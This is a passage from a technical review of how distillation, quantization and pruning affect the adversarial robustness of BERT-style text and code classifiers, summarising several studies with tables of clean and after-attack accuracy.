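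Xu and colleagues report label loyalty and probability loyalty on a scale of 0 to 100. Label loyalty was between 87.7 and 89.7 for all nine models. The post-training quantized model scored 89.6 and kept 40.2% accuracy under attack, while the model with quantization-aware training scored 89.7 and kept only 6.8%. Probability loyalty varied more but did not track robustness either. Pure distillation had the highest value, 89.5, and kept 6.2% accuracy under attack. BERT-of-Theseus had the second lowest, 82.5, and kept 8.3%, almost the same as the teacher. Distilled models have an advantage on this measure because their training minimizes a closely related divergence.

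A student can be loyal to its teacher without being equally robust, because both loyalty measures use only unaltered text. Matching after-attack scores are also weak evidence that the two models behave alike, since the 8.3% of texts that BERT-of-Theseus still classified correctly may not be the ones its teacher still classified correctly under attack.

The loyalty scores also lack a control, because Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune a second, uncompressed BERT-base and measure how often it agreed with the teacher. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement, about one input in nine, comes from compression and how much would appear between any two separately trained models. This uncertainty is greatest for DistilBERT, TinyBERT and quantization-aware training, none of which started from the fine-tuned teacher.

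Researchers have since applied the same idea to much larger models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse after compression, and found many of them in models whose accuracy had barely changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with the earlier version of both measures. A flip count is slightly narrower than label loyalty, which also falls when a model swaps one wrong label for another. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) divides flips into "drops", where only the original model is right, and "leapfrogs", where only the quantized one is. Accuracy depends on the balance between the two, so a compressed model's distance from the original is not enough to tell whether it is better or worse.

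### Retraining and the order of the steps

Xu and colleagues also combined the methods. They retrained the pruned and quantized models, either on the correct labels or by distillation from the teacher, and then quantized some of the retrained models.

| Procedure | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pruning | 80.9 | 9.1 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
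| Head pruning, then fine-tuning | 83.2 | 7.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Head pruning, then distillation | 84.2 | 8.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Head pruning, distillation, then post-training quantization | 80.8 | 38.4 | 89.6 | 86.3 |
| Post-training quantization | 80.7 | 40.2 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| Post-training quantization, then fine-tuning | 82.9 | 7.1 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Post-training quantization, then distillation | 84.1 | 7.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
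| BERT-of-Theseus | 81.8 | 8.3 | 88.1 | 82.5 |
| BERT-of-Theseus with distillation | 82.6 | 8.0 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| BERT-of-Theseus with distillation, then post-training quantization | 80.2 | 36.5 | 89.5 | 80.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning after quantization recovered 2.2 points of clean accuracy but cut after-attack accuracy from 40.2% to 7.1%, below the teacher's 8.1%. Fine-tuning the pruned model lowered its after-attack accuracy less, from 9.1% to 7.2%. Xu and colleagues describe the retrained models as overfitting the data again. The retrained quantized model still used 8-bit numbers, so low precision alone cannot have produced its earlier resistance to the attack.

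Distillation restored clean accuracy and loyalty better than fine-tuning did. When it came after quantization, the model almost matched the teacher on unaltered text, with 84.1% clean accuracy and a label loyalty of 94.0, but its accuracy under attack was only 7.5%. Every model whose final step was post-training quantization kept between 36.5% and 40.2% accuracy under attack, while every other model in these experiments kept between 7.1% and 9.1%. The two orders were not tested on quite the same model, since the versions distilled first were also pruned or had their layers replaced. But those extra steps changed after-attack accuracy by a few points at most, and the difference between the orders is about 30 points.

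Xu and colleagues therefore recommend pruning or replacing layers with a distillation loss, then applying post-training quantization where speed or robustness matters. The combination of BERT-of-Theseus, distillation and quantization ran 3.6 times as fast as the teacher. However, quantization lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points for the distilled pruned model and 2.4 points for the distilled BERT-of-Theseus, and it removed most of the loyalty that distillation had added. A developer who expects few attacks would lose more correct answers by quantizing than they would gain from the extra robustness.

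### A smaller test on SST-2

Xu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on SST-2 with the teacher and four compressed models.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Label loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.0 | 7.5 | 100 |
| Distillation | 91.5 | 7.2 | 93.8 |
| Head pruning | 90.4 | 8.1 | 89.5 |
| Quantization-aware training | 91.4 | 6.6 | 91.8 |
| Post-training quantization | 90.1 | 26.5 | 91.3 |

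Post-training quantization again had by far the highest after-attack accuracy, but here it was 3.5 times the teacher's, compared with five times on MNLI. The loss from distillation was 0.3 points, compared with 1.9 on MNLI, and is too small to be evidence of a real loss. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a similar after-attack accuracy of 27.0% for a quantized BERT under TextFooler on SST-2.

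The SST-2 test makes it less likely that the quantization result is peculiar to MNLI, but both tests used the same attack. Xu and colleagues did not run PWWS, BERT-Attack or PSO, and they did not test whether texts that fool the teacher also fool the quantized model. They therefore could not tell whether the quantized model resists altered text in general or mainly obstructs TextFooler's word-by-word search. No one rated the altered texts, so the scores include an unknown number of substitutions that changed the correct answer.

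The comparison also covers only one size of teacher and, for most methods, one degree of compression. It cannot show whether a student of BERT-large would lose more or less robustness than a student of BERT-base, or whether head pruning would still match the teacher at 20% or 60%. Training settings also varied between methods. For instance, the truncated model was trained with batches of 128 examples and the purely distilled one with batches of 64, so even the most closely matched six-layer models differ in more than their training target.

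## Distilled models under attack

Xu and colleagues found that distilled students were slightly less accurate under attack than their teacher, but the scores were too close to zero to show how much distillation reduces robustness. Other researchers have attacked distilled models on different tasks and with different protocols, and some have examined what a student inherits from its teacher.

### The distillation loss

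A classifier first computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, put a temperature T into this function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for answer i. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one spreads them more evenly. For one training example, the usual loss is

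L = (1 − λ) · T² · Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i) + λ · (−log s)

where p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, s is the student's probability for the correct label at temperature 1, and λ sets the weight of the correct label. The first term is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, and the second is the ordinary training loss. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small λ. The factor T² is there because raising the temperature weakens the first term's pull on the student's weights in proportion to 1/T².

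In an invented example, the correct label for a sentence pair is neutral. The teacher's logits for neutral, entailment and contradiction are 4, 2 and −1, and the student's are 2, 1 and 0.

| | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| Student, T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student, T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

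At T = 2, the sum in the first term is 0.097, and multiplying by T² gives 0.388. The second term is −log 0.665, or 0.408. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.388 + 0.1 × 0.408, or about 0.39. The student already has the right answer, but further training would still push its logits towards the teacher's and widen the gap between neutral and entailment, making this particular text harder for an attacker to flip.

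The formula applies only to the texts in the training set, so it does not constrain what the student does when someone replaces a few words with synonyms. But imitation can sometimes teach a student more than its training examples contain. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained normally on unshifted digits made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74, although it never saw a shifted digit.

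### Pretraining or task, outputs or layers

DistilBERT is distilled during pretraining, with the general-purpose BERT as its teacher. Sanh and colleagues combined three losses, which train the model to predict masked words, match BERT's probabilities and align its internal vectors with BERT's. BERT-PKD is distilled on the target task, from a BERT already fine-tuned for that task, such as sentiment classification.

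BERT-PKD trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate results as well as its outputs. Matching outputs alone doesn't constrain how the student computes its answers. Since the teacher has more layers than the student, the designer must choose which ones the student should copy.

*Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions* (Vengertsev and Sherman, 2024) describes TinyBERT's two-stage distillation from BERT. The student first copies BERT's internal states on Wikipedia text. It then copies a fine-tuned BERT on an enlarged version of the task's training data, matching the layers first and then the logits.

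AdaBERT is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through small sliding filters, so its layers do not correspond directly to BERT's. Its distillation method attaches small classifiers to the layers of both networks and trains AdaBERT's classifiers to give the same answers as BERT's.

### Direct and transfer attacks on SST-2

*RoSearch* (2021) reimplemented AdaBERT and BERT-PKD with a fine-tuned BERT-base as the teacher and attacked all three models with TextFooler. The success rates below are calculated from the two accuracies.

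| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 92.3 | 12.4 | 86.6 | 19.3 | 169 |
| AdaBERT | 6.4 million | 89.0 | 7.1 | 92.0 | 14.0 | 113 |
| BERT-PKD | 67 million | 90.7 | 6.2 | 93.2 | 14.7 | 121 |

Both students kept about half as much accuracy as BERT, and TextFooler changed fewer words and made fewer queries to fool them than to fool BERT. The AG News result is more persuasive because the clean scores are almost identical, 95.0% for BERT and 94.8% for BERT-PKD. BERT kept 27.0% under attack and BERT-PKD kept 18.7%. Xu and colleagues found almost no loss from distillation on SST-2, but their teacher's score was lower, which left less room for a difference. *RoSearch* reports one number per model, so the size of its gap may partly reflect variation between training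 runs.

For the transfer test, *RoSearch* collected the altered texts that had fooled one model and gave them to another.

| Texts that had fooled | AdaBERT's accuracy (%) | BERT-PKD's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 53.7 | 56.4 |
| AdaBERT | 0 | 61.0 |
| BERT-PKD | 56.5 | 0 |

A student with exactly the teacher's weaknesses would score zero on the texts that fooled BERT, while one with none of them would score about 90%, roughly its clean accuracy. Both students got nearly half of these texts wrong. Their accuracy was 47 to 50 points lower under direct attack, mostly because the attack could keep searching until it found words that fooled that particular student. The two tests also use different texts, since the transfer test leaves out those on which the attack on BERT failed.

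The difference between transferred and direct attacks matters to a company that ships a private student of a public teacher. TextFooler fooled BERT on 79.9% of all test sentences, and AdaBERT got 46.3% of those altered sentences wrong. An attacker who could query only BERT would therefore make AdaBERT fail on about 37% of the test set, including some sentences it would have got wrong anyway. With direct access to AdaBERT, the attacker could flip 81.9%. But low transfer does not make a student robust. *RoSearch* found no correlation between a model's scores under transferred and direct attacks, and used only direct attacks to evaluate new student designs.

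The transfer results are not enough to tell whether the students inherited BERT's weaknesses. Texts made against BERT harmed each student slightly more than texts made against the other student did, by 2.8 points for AdaBERT and 4.6 for BERT-PKD. But TextFooler had changed more words in the texts made against BERT, which could explain the difference. There was also no control test on a small model that had never learned from BERT.

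### The unified adversarial framework

Li and colleagues' pooled test, the unified adversarial framework, combines texts made against each of the models they compared. TextFooler may change at most 15% of a text's words. The framework scores each altered text by the cosine similarity between the attacked model's internal representations of the original and altered versions. It discards texts that score 0.5 or less, which have probably changed too much, and those above 0.99, which have hardly changed. It keeps the 1,000 best from each model for large datasets and the 200 best for small ones.

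The BERT comparison covers a DistilBERT fine-tuned without a teacher and several students that started as DistilBERT and learned from a fine-tuned BERT-base. ALP-KD trains the student's layers to match a weighted blend of the teacher's layers. Annealing-KD gradually changes the temperature during training. MATE-KD trains a second network to rewrite parts of the training texts so that student and teacher disagree as much as possible, and trains the student to match the teacher on both the original and rewritten texts. The averages below cover the same seven GLUE tasks.

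| Model | Clean average | Pooled average | Clean MNLI | Pooled MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (teacher) | 82.6 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 89.8 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 78.9 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| ALP-KD | 80.7 | 77.0 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| Annealing-KD | 81.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 90.6 |
| MATE-KD | 82.9 | 79.2 | 84.5 | 91.7 |

On average, students trained with task distillation scored between the plainly fine-tuned student and the teacher, and Combined-KD, the method Li and colleagues propose, came within 0.3 points of the teacher. The order was the same when RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter relative of BERT, taught 82-million-parameter students. The fine-tuned student averaged 65.8, the distilled ones 66.2 to 67.5, and the teacher 70.7. However, the plainly fine-tuned student here is DistilBERT, which had already been distilled in pretraining. The comparison therefore shows what a second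 round of distillation adds, but cannot show whether a distilled student is more robust than a small model trained without a teacher.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On QQP, the fine-tuned DistilBERT scored 86.1, above all three task-distilled students in the table. On MNLI, Annealing-KD and MATE-KD beat the teacher. Almost half of DistilBERT's 4.3-point deficit to the teacher comes from CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are linguistically acceptable. A word swap can easily make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so the recorded label may be wrong after the attack.

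A bigger problem is that every model scored higher on the pooled MNLI texts than on ordinary ones. MATE-KD scored 91.7% on the pool of 6,000, so it got only about 500 wrong, and at least half of the 1,000 texts made against it did not fool it. The MNLI test is therefore much milder than a direct attack. The ranking step may be responsible, because it favours texts whose internal representation has barely changed. The five RoBERTa models had the opposite problem. They all scored between 36.6% and 37.5% on pooled MNLI, little better than guessing, so the test could not separate them either.

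### Distilled models of code

Program code allows a cleaner attack, because renaming a variable throughout a function changes the text the model reads but not the program's behaviour, so the correct answer usually stays the same. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) uses this attack to compare teachers and students on clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and vulnerability prediction (deciding whether a C function has a security flaw).

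The teachers were CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter transformer pretrained on code and its descriptions, and GraphCodeBERT, which also learns how data flow through a program. Two methods, AVATAR and MORPH, produced the students by searching for a small architecture and then training it to match the teacher's probabilities. The students' internal vectors have at most 256 numbers, compared with 768 in the teachers, so they are compressed far more than DistilBERT. The teachers were fine-tuned on half of the training data, and the students learned from the other half.

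Awal and colleagues attacked only examples that a model had classified correctly. Three of their attacks, including ALERT, rename variables and functions. The fourth, CODA, also restructures the code without changing what it does. Each cell below gives percentages for the teacher, the AVATAR student and the MORPH student, in that order.

| Teacher and task | Clean accuracy | ALERT success rate | CODA success rate |
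|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 96.7 / 93.1 / 95.7 | 16.9 / 48.6 / 33.2 | 30.6 / 66.9 / 50.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 96.5 / 93.6 / 96.3 | 15.6 / 29.9 / 35.1 | 42.9 / 58.4 / 59.6 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 61.7 / 60.6 / 59.4 | 59.3 / 90.6 / 64.8 | 78.9 / 84.3 / 72.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 60.8 / 59.3 / 59.7 | 79.6 / 79.5 / 86.1 | 72.5 / 81.2 / 74.5 |

Across all four attacks, the student was easier to fool than its teacher in 27 of 32 comparisons. The clone-detection results are the most informative because the teachers are highly accurate and fairly robust to ALERT, which leaves room for the students to do worse. On vulnerability prediction, a binary task, the models are only about 60% accurate, so attacks on them succeed easily.

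ALERT succeeded 48.6% of the time against the student and 16.9% of the time against the teacher, the widest gap Awal and colleagues report. That is about 2.9 times as often, or 188% more often, though they describe their largest gap as a performance drop "up to 285% greater" than the teacher's.

### Small capacity, fragile teachers and clean training data

*RoSearch* suggests that students are weaker because they have fewer weights, because they copy a teacher that was not robust, and because they were not designed or trained to resist attacks. The first explanation draws on the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The paper's results give it little support, since BERT-PKD has ten times as many parameters as AdaBERT and did no better under direct attack. But BERT-PKD is a transformer and AdaBERT is a convolutional network, so they differ in more than size.

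*RoSearch* tested whether AdaBERT is vulnerable because its teacher is. Adversarial training raised the BERT teacher's after-attack accuracy from 12.4% to 21.3%. AdaBERT's after-attack accuracy was 7.3% when distilled from this teacher, compared with 7.1% when distilled from the ordinary one, and its clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The original teacher's vulnerability therefore did not explain the student's, at least for this pair.

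Distilled models may also be vulnerable because the distillation loss trains students to imitate their teachers only on clean text. The remedy would be to train them to imitate on altered text too. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* calls this adversarial distillation and describes a student that learns to match its teacher on examples made to fool either model. *RoSearch* tried something similar, adding the altered texts from BERT's adversarial training to AdaBERT's training data, but after-attack accuracy rose only to 7.9%. MORPH, one of the code methods, also trains the student on altered code. Its CodeBERT students were harder to fool than AVATAR's under every attack, but its GraphCodeBERT students were harder to fool in only three of eight comparisons. Imitation on altered inputs seems to help sometimes, but these experiments do not separate its effect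 from that of MORPH's different choice of architecture.

### Image experiments on inherited weaknesses

Unlike the text experiments, research on image classifiers has included a control student trained without a teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) altered 5,000 photographs to fool a ResNet50 teacher and succeeded on about 85% of them. They then tested the successful images on smaller ResNet18 networks. The one trained without a teacher misclassified 44.2% of these images, while those distilled from the teacher misclassified 48% to 52%, depending on the distillation method.

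The extra 4 to 8 points are evidence that the students inherited weaknesses from the teacher, because the students had seen only ordinary images and had no access to the teacher's weights. Ojha and colleagues repeated the test on a second pair of networks, using images made to fool an unrelated network. The distilled and independent students did about equally badly, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general. But most of the shared failures had nothing to do with distillation. AdaBERT and BERT-PKD failed on 46.3% and 43.6% of the adversarial texts made to fool BERT, and the image result shows that rates like these can arise without inheritance. The tasks and attacks are too different for a closer comparison.

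Students can inherit useful properties as well. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, and it gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. A student trained independently did so 71.3% of the time. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on photographs without the colour changes reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two. Imitation on clean data can therefore pass on some resistance to changes that the student never saw. Much less passed from a transformer to a convolutional student in the same experiments. *RoSearch* also tried to pass robustness from a transformer to a convolutional student, so its negative result may not apply to transformer students such as DistilBERT.

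Students may also inherit a teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. One control replaced the teacher's probabilities with uninformative targets that gave every answer equal probability. This control often had the best accuracy, which suggests that part of distillation's benefit comes from softer targets and has little to do with the teacher. Students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did, and where the resemblance was larger, it was mainly in the errors. In one image experiment, students agreed with the teacher's wrong answers about 12 points more often than the best control did, while the increase for right answers was far smaller. Some of this imbalance is expected,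 because independent models already agree on most of the inputs that a good teacher gets right. These measurements used ordinary data, but Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted a specific error in a teacher and found that distillation could copy it to the student.

### Whether TinyBERT keeps BERT's confidence

A student could also be easier to fool because it is less sure of its correct answers, so an attacker would have less probability to shift. Vengertsev and Sherman measured part of this for TinyBERT by comparing the probabilities that student and teacher gave to their chosen label on inputs where they agreed. They counted confidence as preserved if the root mean square difference was at most 0.05 on the training data. The six-layer student had 67 million parameters and the four-layer one 14.5 million.

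| Task | Six layers, training data | Six layers, held-out data | Four layers, training data | Four layers, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| QQP | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| QNLI | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| CoLA | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.129 |
| RTE | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| MRPC | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.075 |

The six-layer student passed, with a score of 0.05 or below, on SST-2, QQP and QNLI, the three tasks with the most original training data. The four-layer student did not pass on any task. After changes to the training settings, mainly those for the final output-matching stage, the six-layer student also passed on the other three. The threshold is arbitrary, and on held-out data only the six-layer SST-2 student would have met it. The measure squares the differences, so it does not indicate whether the student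 was more or less confident than BERT.

Vengertsev and Sherman did not attack these models, so their results cannot show whether preserving the teacher's confidence protects a student. Xu and colleagues found that probability loyalty did not track robustness, which suggests that preserving confidence gives little protection.

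## Pruned models under attack

Xu and colleagues found that removing 45% of BERT's attention heads left it about as easy to fool on MNLI as before, and that retraining the pruned model made it slightly easier to fool. They tried only one kind of pruning, at one sparsity. Other researchers have since removed individual weights at several sparsities, and some have chosen the surviving weights so that the pruned model resists attacks better than the full one.

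### Masks and lottery tickets

A mask assigns a 0 or a 1 to each part of the network that pruning may remove. Multiplying each weight by its mask value deletes the weights whose mask value is 0. Pruning methods differ in how they choose the mask and what they do with the surviving weights.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero by setting them to 0, in several rounds, retraining the model between rounds. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) removed 10% of the weights per round. They measured sparsity against the 84 million weights in BERT-base's transformer layers, so their 50% sparse model still had about 68 million of BERT's 110 million weights. Head pruning uses a much coarser mask, with one value for each of the 144 heads, which hold about 197,000 weights each.

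After training and pruning, the lottery-ticket procedure also resets the surviving weights to the values they had before fine-tuning, then fine-tunes only those weights. The name comes from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone. The invented example below applies magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity to six weights.

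| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.55 | 0.12 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pruned model | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
| Lottery ticket | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |

Fine-tuning moved weight 2 away from zero and weight 3 towards it, so the mask keeps weight 2 even though it was initially one of the smallest. The mask therefore carries information about the task even after the reset. If weights 1 to 3 made up one head and weights 4 to 6 another, head pruning could keep only the first three or the last three.

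Mask training learns which weights to remove and leaves their values frozen. Each weight has a score, and the mask keeps the weights whose scores reach a threshold. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the model's errors. Liu and colleagues applied this to pretrained BERT, and below 50% sparsity the result was competitive with a fully fine-tuned BERT. Deleting weights can thus be a form of training, and its effect on robustness depends on the objective used to choose the mask.

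### Searching for robust tickets

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, chose the mask to resist attacks. They started from a BERT-base fine-tuned on the task and kept its weights fixed during the search. A mask of zeros and ones cannot be adjusted in small steps, so they replaced each value with a random one that training can shift gradually:

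s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + log α) / β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function maps its input to the same range, β controls how sharply s clusters near the two ends, and training adjusts α for each weight. The second line stretches s slightly and clips the result to that range, so a value of s below about 0.08 gives a mask of exactly 0, and one above about 0.92 gives exactly 1. A larger α makes the weight more likely to be kept.

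The search minimizes L_adv(m) + λR(m). The first term is the model's average loss when an attacker shifts the numerical representation of each text, within a fixed distance, in the direction that increases the loss most. R(m) is the average probability that a mask value is not zero, so a larger λ favors deleting more weights. After 20 passes through the training data, Zheng and colleagues ranked the weights by α, removed the lowest, reset the rest to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them without adversarial training. The gain in robustness therefore has to come from the choice of weights.

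The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger; TextBugger can also misspell words. The main tests used IMDB (long film reviews), AG News and SST-2, with results averaged over five runs. In the table, FreeLB is a full-size BERT with adversarial training, and the last three columns give accuracy after attack.

| Dataset and sparsity | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
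|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 20% | Full BERT | 94.1 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 25.8 |
| | Ordinary ticket | 94.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 |
| | FreeLB (not pruned) | 94.8 | 22.6 | 27.2 | 36.0 |
| | Robust ticket | 93.8 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| AG News, 40% | Full BERT | 94.7 | 3.8 | 14.9 | 41.5 |
| | Ordinary ticket | 93.7 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 36.8 |
| | FreeLB (not pruned) | 95.2 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 51.7 |
| | Robust ticket | 94.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 | 53.4 |
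| SST-2, 30% | Full BERT | 92.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 29.4 |
| | Ordinary ticket | 92.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 29.1 |
| | FreeLB (not pruned) | 91.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 42.4 |
| | Robust ticket | 90.9 | 17.9 | 26.7 | 42.1 |

Ordinary lottery tickets were easier to fool than full BERT in all nine comparisons, although the gap on SST-2 was less than a point. Random pruning did more damage. When Zheng and colleagues deleted randomly chosen weights at the same sparsity in each layer, clean accuracy fell by about a point on IMDB and AG News, but accuracy under TextBugger attacks fell by 17 and 14 points.

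The robust tickets beat full BERT in every case and FreeLB in eight of nine. Their advantage over FreeLB is very large on IMDB and modest on AG News. At 30% sparsity on MNLI, the robust ticket kept 18.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 7.7% for full BERT, and lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy. On QQP it kept 47.2%, compared with 24.8% for full BERT.

The choice of sparsity favours the robust tickets somewhat. Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90%, reported the one at which the robust ticket resisted attacks best, and gave the ordinary ticket the same sparsity. This could account for small differences, but not for a 43-point gain on IMDB.

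### Where the robustness comes from

Zheng and colleagues also removed or changed parts of their method and attacked the resulting models with TextFooler. The table gives after-attack accuracy.

| Model | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 12.2 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Robust ticket | 55.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 |
| Mask learned without the adversarial loss | 5.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Magnitude pruning with the adversarial loss | 15.1 | 16.1 | 6.2 |
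| Robust mask, surviving weights randomized | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Full-size BERT, pruned positions randomized | 13.4 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
| The same, fine-tuned for 10 passes instead of 3 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 27.5 |

Without the adversarial loss, the same search produced tickets that were easier to fool than full BERT, so sparsity alone did not help. Magnitude pruning did little better than full BERT even with the adversarial loss, perhaps because the size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect on robustness.

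The models in the last two rows had as many weights as full BERT, but Zheng and colleagues put random values in place of the pretrained ones that the robust ticket deletes. On SST-2, with longer training, this full-size network matched the robust ticket, so the gain there came from discarding particular pretrained values, not from having fewer weights. On IMDB, however, it remained 37 points behind, so deleting the weights did matter. Zheng and colleagues conclude that some of BERT's pretrained weights add nothing to accuracy and may harm robustness.

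As Zheng and colleagues pruned more of the model, its robustness first rose and then fell faster than its clean accuracy. At the highest sparsities, the robust ticket was no harder to fool than an ordinary one.

### Pruning without retraining

Retraining probably reduces robustness, since Xu and colleagues saw after-attack accuracy fall whenever they fine-tuned a compressed model on the correct labels. In *Towards Robust Pruning*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2023) prune without retraining. They argue that a sparse model resists attacks to the extent that it keeps its pretrained knowledge, because without it the model cannot recognise a synonym as related to the original word. Their method therefore tries to preserve each layer's output.

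They first built a robust teacher by fine-tuning BERT with ten different settings, half of them with adversarial training. They ranked the resulting models by after-attack accuracy and averaged the weights of those that improved the combined model. Then they pruned this teacher one layer at a time, using between 256 and 1,024 sentences to see what inputs each layer receives. If W is the layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ the sparse one and X the inputs, the aim is to minimize

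‖WX − ŴX‖²

The method deletes one weight at a time and adjusts the others in the same row to compensate. For example, if a row has weights of 0.3 and 0.5 on two inputs that are always equal, deleting the first and raising the second to 0.8 leaves the output unchanged. In practice inputs are only partly correlated, so the method uses their correlations to choose the weight whose deletion the others can best compensate for. Pruning one layer also changes the input to the next, so Li and colleagues recompute the correlations and refit the next layer's weights before pruning it.

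Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then after-attack accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Model | Sparsity | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0% | 92.3 / 12.7 | 94.7 / 19.1 | 95.1 / 7.4 |
| Weight-averaged teacher | 0% | 91.4 / 30.4 | 94.4 / 48.5 | 95.2 / 44.4 |
| Magnitude pruning, retrained | 50% | 92.6 / 4.8 | 94.9 / 7.1 | 94.1 / 7.7 |
| Ordinary ticket | 50% | 91.6 / 2.8 | 93.5 / 10.1 | 93.2 / 4.6 |
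| Robust ticket | 50% | 90.5 / 24.8 | 94.8 / 28.8 | 93.2 / 31.5 |
| Layer-copying method | 30% | 90.2 / 42.3 | 93.8 / 48.6 | 94.6 / 57.3 |
| Layer-copying method | 50% | 88.3 / 43.1 | 93.4 / 48.5 | 94.2 / 53.2 |
| Robust ticket | 87.5% | 85.2 / 7.8 | 91.8 / 8.3 | 89.2 / 6.5 |
| Layer-copying method | 87.5% | 85.6 / 37.6 | 92.4 / 41.3 | 91.6 / 35.6 |

Magnitude pruning of the same robust teacher produced models less robust than ordinary BERT on SST-2 and AG News, even though their clean accuracy on both datasets was higher than the teacher's. Adding adversarial training to the retraining raised after-attack accuracy to at most 14.3%. The layer-copying method kept or increased the teacher's robustness at 50% sparsity. The two methods also delete different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

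Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) separate the effects of pruning and retraining more clearly in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. Pruning image classifiers that had already had adversarial training significantly reduced both their clean accuracy and their accuracy under attack. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored clean accuracy but reduced robustness further, while fine-tuning on adversarial examples improved it.

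The layer-copying method remained robust under other attacks. At 50% sparsity on SST-2, it kept 52.0% accuracy under BERT-Attack and 50.3% under TextBugger, compared with 28.3% and 35.6% for the robust ticket. With BERT-large, after-attack accuracy on SST-2 was 47.1% for the pruned model and 36.4% for the teacher. Clean accuracy on SST-2 with BERT-base was about three points lower than the teacher's. The method needs no retraining after pruning, but it requires ten fine-tuning runs beforehand.

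The results do not establish that retaining pretrained knowledge makes the pruned model robust. Li and colleagues cite as evidence that its internal representations stay closer to the teacher's than a magnitude-pruned model's do, but their method was designed to keep them close. A perfect copy would be only as robust as the teacher, whereas the pruned model was 13 points more robust on SST-2 and 9 points more robust on IMDB. Li and colleagues attribute this to a regularizing effect of sparsity. Xu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for post-training quantization, but neither group tested it.

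### Pruning with a loss against shortcuts

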